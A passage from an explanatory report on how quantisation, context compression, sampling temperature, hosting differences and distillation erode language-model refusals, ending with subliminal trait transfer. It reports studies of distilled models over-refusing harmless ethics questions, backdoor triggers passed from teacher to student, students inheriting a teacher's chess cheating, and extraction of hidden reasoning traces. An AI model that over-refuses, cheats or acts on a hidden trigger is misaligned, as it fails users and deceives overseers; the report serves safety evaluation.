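2. Count how many layers cause substantial losses on their own.
3. In the most sensitive layer, compare one shared scale with a separate scale for each channel, and calculate 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale).
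4. If the result is above 70%, give each group of 64 channels its own scale. If it is below 30%, keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits. In between, or when many layers are sensitive, combine the two.

Qwen-2.5-7B still lost 88.2% of its refusals with smaller groups, but keeping two layers at 16 bits nearly solved the problem. The rules for choosing a remedy are loose, however. Mistral-7B scored 76.9% and had 12 sensitive layers out of 32, which calls for both remedies, yet the repair in the table uses smaller groups alone. Protecting more layers can also make the result worse, as it did when Qwen-2.5-7B kept its first four layers at 16 bits instead of its first two. An operator should therefore repeat the refusal test after any repair.

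Operators also save time by approximating intermediate results other than the cache. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* examined seven techniques for approximating activations and found that they consistently reduced safety across ten models.

### Compressing long inputs

Shortening the model's input also saves memory. In context compression, a second network called an encoder turns a text into a smaller set of vectors, and the chat model works from these instead of the original tokens. Developers train the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the text.

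Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested two kinds of encoder. ICAE always produces the same number of vectors, while ARC produces more for longer texts. Nguyen and Lin used 156 harmful prompts of their own and two public sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows refusal rates without and with compression.

| Model and encoder | Own prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
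|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 96.15% → 36.54% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.46% → 70.19% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97.44% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.62% → 90.96% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.82% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.69% → 20.38% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC | 20.51% → 8.97% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.88% → 31.54% |

Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons, though by very different amounts. Nguyen and Lin suggest that training an encoder only to preserve meaning does not teach it to preserve whatever triggers a refusal. Their measurements inside two of the models support this. Harmful requests normally produced strong activity along the refusal direction, but after compression the activity resembled that of requests the model accepts.

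The experiment compressed the entire request, which is harsher than normal use. Most systems compress only a long document and leave the user's question as ordinary text, so a harmful question would still reach the model uncompressed. The result is more relevant to harmful instructions inside the document. The AI judge also recorded only whether the model refused, so some of the replies that were not refusals may have been useless rather than harmful.

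Nguyen and Lin's fix, Memory Steering, changes the compressed vectors before the chat model receives them. They encoded each training prompt twice, once as written and once with a note that it violated safety guidelines, and averaged the differences between the two encodings. A small classifier estimates how likely each vector is to carry unsafe content, and the software adds the average difference in proportion to that estimate. With ICAE, this brought refusals close to their original level. The method doesn't work with ARC, whose number of vectors varies, and it depends on the classifier detecting harmful content that the chat model now misses.

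### Temperature and quantisation together

To apply a temperature *T*, the software divides each token's score by *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / *T*).

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model begins its reply to a harmful request by refusing 90% of the time and by complying 10% of the time. At 0.5, the chance of compliance falls to about 1%, and at zero the model always refuses, so a test at zero would find only refusals. But a user who sent the request ten times at a temperature of 1 would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one reply that begins to comply.

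Operators often both quantise a model and raise its temperature, so the two risks might multiply. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested this on nine models at three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six AI judges labelled the resulting replies, about 322,000 in total.

The combined harm was usually smaller than the sum of the separate harms, and the effects did not multiply. Prasad and Pal's index, which is negative when the combined harm is smaller than that sum, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. Quantising to 4 bits clearly raised the success rate of harmful requests only in SmolLM3-3B, which was already the weakest model. Its rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

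Temperature had a larger effect, but mainly on consistency. At a temperature of 1, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% in vulnerable models, even where the average success rate had changed little. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found the same pattern on 876 prompts. The flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at a temperature of zero to 23.6% at 1. Average compliance across four models was lowest at 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

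Changing the sampling temperature shifts average safety in some models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made models based on Llama more harmful on average but had no visible effect on those based on Mistral. *SafeChain* (2025) found that the safety score of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Testers should therefore sample at the temperature users will have, and report both the average score and how often replies to the same prompt disagree.

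### Why the same model differs between hosts

Many companies can host the same open model, each with its own software and settings. Even the chat template can cause problems if it differs from the format used in the model's training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to make Kimi K2, running on vLLM, match the near-perfect tool calling of Moonshot's own service. Its main advice is to use copies of the model with updated chat templates.

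Moonshot AI has complained about such differences for some time. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* says that Kimi K2's performance varies between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check. The company's first tool for checking this, documented in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service.

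Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the release of Kimi K2.6, reports that many of the odd benchmark scores Moonshot investigated came from wrong sampling settings. The company then fixed the temperature at 1.0 in the model's thinking mode on its own service. It also found widespread differences between hosts that were harder to explain, and released a broader set of six checks. The first confirms that a host enforces the required settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that a host fails if it silently accepts a wrong value.

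The other five checks cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, competition mathematics, tool calls and coding. The mathematics test needs very long answers, which expose cache bugs and quantisation damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of the six checks measures refusals, so a host could pass them all while using a cache format that weakens safety.

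### How outsiders can detect a changed model

A customer who sees only a host's replies can still compare them with replies from a trusted copy of the model. The comparison should test whether the replies differ more than two sets from the same model would, because requiring an exact match is too strict. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosts and always took the most probable token, but the replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of two models.

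Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test.

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Collect ten replies to each from the host and ten from the trusted copy, all at a temperature of 1.
2. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token (or the same character, if the host returns only text).
3. Calculate the average match within the host's replies, plus the average match within the trusted replies, minus twice the average match between the two sets.
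4. Shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

If replies within each set match at 12 positions on average and replies from different sets match at 10, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10), or 4. Two identical models would give a result near zero. The measure is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two sets of samples.

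In simulations with 8-bit and 4-bit builds, watermarked text and other changes, the test caught a typical change 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then used it to audit 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services differed from the weights Meta had published, far more than chance would produce.

A failed test doesn't show what changed or whether the change did harm. The search company Perplexity's service failed every test, apparently because its replies were less varied than the original's, which could come from sampling settings alone. Passing doesn't show that a model is unchanged either. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two providers that disclosed changes affecting outputs, in its case quantisation. Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper declares this conflict of interest.

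Cai and colleagues found the same test less reliable. It caught 8-bit builds of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but no better than chance if the host used the 8-bit build for only a fifth of its replies. The two studies used similar prompts and reply lengths, so an auditor should first measure how well the test works on the model in question. Text classifiers that can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time scored around 50%, the same as guessing, when they compared 8-bit builds with their originals.

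A dishonest host can also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues consider two stronger options:

- The host can return the probability of each token as well as the text. These numbers are much more sensitive to a change of weights, but many hosts don't provide them, and they vary a little with hardware and software.
- The host can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that certifies which software and weights are running. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, this cut total output by less than 3%. Customers then have to trust the chip maker, and hosts have to agree to it.

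Newer tests make better use of limited data. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that takes one reply per prompt from the host and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the host's tokens rank among the likely ones as often as they should. *AgentProv* (2026) compares an agent's choice of tools rather than its wording. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a service diverts to another model.

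Some of these tests are designed to ignore changes of settings because their purpose is to catch fraud. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a different model in 78% of cases but a small change of temperature in only 8%, and presents this as a success. This limits the test's use for safety testing, because a model served with the right weights but a higher temperature may refuse less consistently.

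### When the developer's own service goes wrong

Faults can also appear when a developer hosts its own model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

- The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the system spread its load then raised this to 16% in the worst hour.
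- The second came from a faulty setting on one type of chip. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies.
- The third was in the code that finds the most probable tokens. Some operations ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could disagree about which token was the most likely, and that token sometimes vanished from the choice. A fix for this problem exposed a second error in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip.

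Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The first bug would have been hard to catch anyway, because it affected 0.8% of requests and a test of 400 prompts would meet it about three times. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could be affected repeatedly while another noticed nothing. The bug's reach varied by host too. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic responded by building more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the live service. Its account covers the quality of replies and gives no figures for refusals.

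A second episode, in 2026, involved the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes: a different default for how much the model reasons, a caching change that discarded its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. Customers who used the model through Anthropic's API were not affected. The company added the instruction on 16 April and removed it four days later, after finding that it had made the model worse at coding. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems.

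InfoQ (2026) gives the reasons: staff were using different builds from customers, the caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, had analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude was doing less research before it edited code. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public build, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt.

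## What does a student model learn from its teacher, and what does it lose?

Quantisation and serving settings start from the weights a developer trained, while distillation produces new weights. The student therefore keeps a behaviour of the teacher only if something in the training passes it on. Students usually gain the abilities their training text exercises. Safeguards carry over much less reliably. In one experiment, two of three students became easier to misuse after training on a safer model's refusals.

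Comparing a student with its original is also less simple, because either the teacher or the model the student was before distillation could count as the original. The student can perform worse than one while improving on the other.

### How a student trains on a teacher

The classic method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, makes the student match the teacher's probabilities. If *p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at a temperature *T*, training minimises, at each position in a text,

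loss = *T*² × Σ *p(v)* × ln( *p(v)* / *q(v)* ).

This is the KL divergence with a temperature added. A temperature above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. Flattening also makes the corrections to the weights smaller, and the factor *T*² compensates for this.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can come next. The teacher gives them scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the student gives them 3, 0 and 1.

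| Token | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Student, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 2 | Student, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 86.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% | 62.9% |
| Sydney | 11.7% | 4.2% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Paris | 1.6% | 11.4% | 9.0% | 23.1% |

The loss is 0.11 at a temperature of 1 and 0.36 at a temperature of 2. Both models would answer "Canberra", so the answer alone would teach the student very little. The probabilities also show that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Paris.

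Many hosted models return only text, but a developer can still collect such a teacher's answers, or its reasoning traces (the steps it writes before answering), and train the student to predict them token by token. The weakness of this method, as *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) explains, is that the student practises only on text the teacher wrote. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has not practised recovering, and the errors compound over a long reply.

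In on-policy distillation, the student writes the reply itself and the teacher grades every token. Lu compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster play, and the on-policy kind to having a coach grade each of your own moves. The usual loss swaps the roles of the two models:

loss = Σ *q(v)* × ln( *q(v)* / *p(v)* ),

added up over the positions in the student's own reply.

The swap matters for refusals because the swapped loss penalises a student for writing what the teacher would not, while the ordinary loss mainly penalises it for failing to write what the teacher would. If the teacher begins to comply with a harmful request 0.1% of the time and the student 10% of the time, and both refuse otherwise, the ordinary loss is about 0.10 and the swapped loss about 0.37.

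### Which abilities transfer

Early results were discouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues that Lu cites, found that students could learn a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy, so a fluent student could look much better than it was.

Distillation has since worked better with reasoning models, at least on problems with checkable answers. In early 2025, DeepSeek released several small models trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, and many developers have copied the approach. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models, some of them distilled, with ordinary chat models. The reasoning models scored 70.8% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% for the chat models. On a harder competition, the reasoning models scored 20.0% and the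 chat models 6.7%.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on the same mathematics questions with each method alone, and also used both methods together on models with up to 3 billion weights. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either one alone.

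Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve at all. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and it then makes correct solutions more frequent. A test of the student straight after distillation can therefore badly underestimate what it will be able to do after reinforcement learning.

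A good score also doesn't show that the student works the way the teacher does. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a distilled reasoning model may give correct answers without checking its work or recognising which problems are too hard, as the teacher does. A distilled agent could lose the teacher's ability to recover from a failed step. Kini and colleagues found something similar when they asked models about events later than their training data. The chat models declined to answer 24.5% of the questions and the distilled models only 8.2%.

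*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that students copy a teacher's errors disproportionately, and do so more as training relies more on the teacher. Random controls often improved accuracy as much as distillation did, or more, so a higher score is weak evidence that a student learned from its teacher.

### OpenAI's study of cyber ability

A student may learn skills that the teacher's developer wanted to restrict. For example, a teacher that helps programmers find weaknesses in their own software produces harmless text, but a student trained on enough of it may also learn to attack other people's software. In a study published on 20 November 2026, OpenAI tested how much the teacher's hidden reasoning adds to this risk.

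In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, every run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student trained on the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, all of which a customer normally sees. In the other condition, it had the teacher's exact reasoning traces, which OpenAI keeps from customers.

OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, gives results for a teacher that worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity. After supervised training, the student with the exact traces usually did better than the other student. After further training, it did better only at the largest computation budget tested, and the other student did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further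 training as reinforcement learning and the computation as the amount a model uses while it answers, but omits the reversal at smaller budgets.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning traces may limit the spread of offensive cyber ability. The evidence for this is mixed. The advantage at the largest budget is worrying, because a determined attacker can let a model work for a long time, but at smaller budgets the traces gave no lasting benefit. The study also measures only what exact traces add to the visible output, and hiding them would prevent little if the visible output already teaches most of the skill.

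OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since competitors could use the same traces to build rival products. It published the study alongside a description of new protections for GPT-6.2 Astra. In its own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time before the protections and 0.2% after. But OpenAI reported the reversal, even though that result weakens its case.

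Javaheri and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, reached a less favourable conclusion about such protections. In their experiments, students without the exact traces did worse after distillation but caught up after reinforcement learning. They also tested a defence that distorts the teacher's text. At the two weaker settings, which lowered the teacher's own score by 10% and 30%, the student's disadvantage almost vanished after reinforcement learning. These students had at most 3 billion weights and learned only mathematics, so the results don't settle whether the same holds for cyber skills in a large model. But like OpenAI's results, they indicate that testing straight after supervised training exaggerates the value of the exact traces.

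RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. If so, some students will keep acquiring abilities from teachers whose developers object, and testers need to know whether those students also acquire the teachers' safeguards.

A student model loses some of its teacher's safeguards because they were never in the teacher's weights. OpenAI runs separate classifiers that screen requests and replies, and it closes accounts that appear to belong to a copying campaign. A student cannot learn these safeguards from the teacher's text, so whoever deploys it has to build replacements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, objects to unauthorised distillation on safety grounds mainly because the student can gain the teacher's abilities without its protections.

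### What happens to the safeguards in the weights

Kini and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Measure | Chat models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.91 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyped replies, instructions that encourage bias in general | 1.82 | 8.75 |
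| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.72 | 20.28 |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.36 | 5.12 |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of disclosing | 96.53 | 49.70 |
| Correct verdicts on short ethics questions | 59.14 | 52.49 |
| Refusals of the same harmless ethics questions | 0.52 | 32.00 |

On a separate set of prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%.

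The distilled models were thus better at protecting personal data and worse on most other measures. The improvement in privacy came with more refusals, so it may have the same cause as the refusals of harmless ethics questions. But the models also resisted far fewer harmful prompts and attempted more questions about events they could not know of, so they had not become more cautious overall. A single refusal rate would not show these differences, and neither would a general measure of change such as KL divergence. On the toxicity prompts, the KL divergence from the chat model was 357 for a distilled model and 346 for one trained with reinforcement learning, yet average toxicity rose by under 3 points with distillation and by nearly 14 with reinforcement learning.

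It is less clear that distillation destroyed anything. Kini and colleagues treat the chat models as the starting point, but according to DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company built its distilled 1.5-billion-weight model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, not the chat model in the comparison. The distilled model may therefore never have had the chat model's safety training to lose. The difference is real for someone choosing between the two models whatever its cause, but a developer needs to know the cause because a model that never learned to refuse needs a different remedy from one that lost the ability during distillation.

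The training recipe also matters, so knowing that a model is distilled is little guide to how it will behave. Kini and colleagues put models trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces in a separate group, although DeepSeek's distilled models also learned from written reasoning. The separate group did much worse, scoring 41.93% for toxicity and refusing 82.73% of the harmless ethics questions.

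### When copying refusals backfires

The obvious remedy is to train the student on the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, because safety training is mostly in English and harmful requests in other languages often get through.

Zhang and colleagues sent about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three smaller chat models on its replies. They could not train the students to match o1-mini's output probabilities, because o1-mini doesn't provide them. The training kept the students' original weights fixed and added small matrices, equal to about 0.5% of the model, to adjust their output. The researchers then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, including some languages that were not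 in the training set. o1-mini gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of these test prompts.

| Student | Unsafe replies before | Unsafe replies after | School mathematics before | School mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |

Repeated runs confirmed the rises for Gemma and Qwen3, but the rise for Llama could be due to chance. The AI judge's labels differed from people's on 4.6% of a sample, which makes the small rise for Qwen3 less certain than the large one for Gemma. Larger size did not reliably prevent a rise. In further tests on three models with 12 to 14 billion weights, the rate rose by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

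Much of the problem seems to come from the teacher's replies. Another AI model classified 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline, meaning safe but detailed treatments of sensitive subjects such as controversial history. A strong model can discuss these subjects and stop before the reply becomes unsafe, but a student trained on such replies may learn to engage with the requests without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed the borderline replies, two students gave unsafe replies less often, although the losses in mathematics remained.

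They also suspect that the narrow training overwrote some of the students' earlier safety training. This is plausible, since the students also got worse at mathematics, and it would explain why a student can become less safe than both its teacher and the model it was before distillation. A developer who compared the student only with the teacher would see that the student was less safe, but not that distillation had made it less safe.

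### When safety follows ability

A reasoning model uses its reasoning in nearly every text it writes, but it refuses only under certain conditions, and a student that never meets those conditions in training has little chance to learn the refusal. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested this with teachers that refused almost every time a particular trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text inherited little of this behaviour. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities could inherit much more, because probabilities reveal tendencies that rarely show in the text. Benchmark performance, a much broader property, passed to students under both methods.

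An artificial trigger is narrower than a real safety policy, which covers many kinds of request. But the result suggests that a developer who wants refusals to transfer should include requests that warrant refusal when training the student, and use more of the teacher's signal than just its finished text.

On-policy distillation does both when the prompts are suitable. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to pass on an unusually durable form of safety. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned about harm during pre-training, from web pages that its developers had rewritten as safe explanations, refusals or educational articles. Such a model still mostly refuses harmful requests after later fine-tuning, but it is weak at general tasks.

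The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. It wrote continuations to prompts from the teacher's safety data, and the teacher scored each token. These scores made up 70% of the training loss, and ordinary chat and safety examples the rest. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on harmless school mathematics to test whether it would still refuse harmful requests. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply, averaged over four test sets, and ability is the average score on four general tests.

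| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model, with the usual safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
| Student, usual safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| Student, trained on the safety-pretrained teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| Student, on-policy with an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
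| Student, on-policy with the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

Lasting safety needed both the right teacher and the on-policy method. Refusal tests run before the mathematics fine-tuning would not have revealed this. The student trained on the teacher's text looked nearly as safe as the on-policy student at that point (0.31% against 0.16%), but after the fine-tuning its rate was three times as high. For an open model that other people will fine-tune, the most important property is whether its safety lasts through that training, and a refusal test on the released weights does not measure this.

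The protection weakened in larger students from another model family. After fine-tuning, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 11.86% of the time with on-policy distillation and 16.66% with the usual safety training. When 20% or more of the fine-tuning data was deliberately harmful, the on-policy student was no safer than one with the usual training, although the teacher still was. Shang and colleagues had only one small teacher. They left quantisation and pruning of the students to future work, so nobody can yet assume that safety passed on in this way survives rounding to 4 bits.

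The same method can pass on a teacher's lack of dangerous knowledge. In one experiment, the teacher had never seen hazardous biology in pre-training, but the student, Zephyr-7B, had. After distillation, the student scored 31.3% on a test of such knowledge, and 32.0% after later training on mathematics. A standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model did better at first, at 28.1%, but the score rose to 36.3% after the mathematics training. The distilled student was more stable but had less general ability, scoring 51.4% on average against 56.9%.

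### Too much of the teacher

If a teacher refuses too often, a student that matches it perfectly will too. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) shows that this risk can depend on the prompt format. With one format, a Gemma 3 student refused 10% of harmless requests and its teacher refused 32%, so successful distillation would have made the student more restrictive. With another format, the student refused 19.5% and the teacher 12%. Before training begins, testers should therefore measure how often the teacher refuses harmless requests, using the same prompt format as the training.

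A student can learn safety from its teacher without also learning to refuse harmless requests. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher pushed so strongly towards refusal that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Students trained by on-policy distillation learned the teacher's safety but did not refuse the same instructions excessively. The method concentrates the teacher's influence on part of the student's behaviour instead of making the student copy everything the teacher does.

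A teacher can also pass on flaws that an ordinary safety test would not find. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) gave clean students a teacher that behaved safely except when a hidden trigger appeared. Even with only a small share of the training data poisoned, the trigger produced harmful behaviour in the student in up to 70% of attempts. Limiting the size of each correction during training delayed the transfer when there was little poisoned data. A developer who distils for safety therefore has to trust the teacher's origin as well as its test results. In *Imprinting* (2026), even correct answers to ordinary questions moved students' later safety decisions in opposite directions, depending on which teacher had written the answers.

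## Can a student pick up traits that are not visible in its training data?

A student can pick up such traits, at least when it starts from the same weights as its teacher. In experiments, students have acquired preferences, skills and destructive habits from text that showed no obvious sign of them. The effect varies widely in strength between models, and even between runs of the same training. It is usually much weaker when the teacher and student come from different model families, although some traits still pass between unrelated models after the training data is filtered, probably through other mechanisms.

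### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has five steps.

1. Give a language model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
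4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This is the student.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl. A control student trains on numbers that the same model wrote without the owl instruction, to test whether training on numbers is enough to change the answer.

Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI models that outsiders can no longer fine-tune. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work on open models, with 10,000 number lists per student. They confirmed the effect for animals and found a stronger one for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its replies, against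 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier barely distinguished the numbers of a teacher with a preference for pandas from the control's, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen, students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

### Why copying unrelated outputs changes the student

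A model uses the same weights for every subject, so a change that makes it like owls also slightly alters the numbers it writes. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero, shows what happens when a student copies those numbers. Its liking for owls is 2*a* + *b*, and its output on number lists is *a* + *b*.

One small training step towards owls raises *a* by 0.2 and *b* by 0.1, because *a* counts twice as much in the owl score. This gives the teacher an owl score of 0.5 and a number output of 0.3. The student starts with both weights at zero and trains only to match the number output. Both weights affect that output equally, so a small step raises each by the same amount, say 0.03. The student's owl score is now 2 × 0.03 + 0.03, or 0.09, although it has never trained on owls.

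The same argument works for billions of weights. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let *J* record how strongly each weight affects each output on the training text. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by *J*Δ. A training step of size *η* that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

δ = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ.

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

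Δ · δ = *η* |*J*Δ|²,

which cannot be negative, because it contains a square. The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the training outputs at all. If the teacher's change was itself a small step towards liking owls, the student moves towards liking owls too. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) explains, this is true whatever text the teacher writes.

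The argument fails for a student from another model family, because its weights affect its outputs differently from the teacher's. If the owl score in the toy student were *b* − *a*, the same training step on the numbers would raise both weights by 0.03 and leave the score at zero.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the first step of training, while real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on digits, then trained students on images of random noise to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs. The students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Each training correction pointed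 only very slightly towards better digit recognition. But when Kitkana and Arora removed that small part, accuracy fell to 10%, while the students copied the extra outputs as well as before.

In the owl experiment, the preference comes from a system prompt and the teacher's weights never change, so the proof does not cover it directly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that training on the numbers teaches the student to add a similar vector. When they removed the vector while the teacher was writing, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students also did not pick up preferences for four animals whose vectors could not change the original model's preference.

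This also helps explain the weak effect across families, since models represent the same idea in different ways. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo 3's own vectors for various traits to its activations, it became worse at predicting numbers from Qwen teachers with the same traits. Training on those numbers would therefore do little to push OLMo towards the traits.

### How training affects the transfer

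Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a very common method that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap but a more general cause. They trained students on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full training and 87% of the time with the smallest possible add-on. Larger add-ons also transmitted the preference strongly if a penalty kept their weights small, so the cause is not specific to LoRA. They suggest that such limits push the student towards simple solutions, and that sharing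 the teacher's preference is a simple way to reproduce its numbers. They reported each method's result at the training speed that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

More data also strengthened the effect. Training all the weights produced it too, but required orders of magnitude more lists than training a small add-on. A developer who trains all the weights on a very large set of teacher outputs therefore cannot rely on the 3% figure.

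Students can acquire skills and behaviours as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated everyday requests. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. In a chess environment where a model can win only by cheating, students trained only on number lists from a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, which strengthens transfer. A student from another model family, trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers, scored 9.5% at counting letters, against 9.3% for its control.

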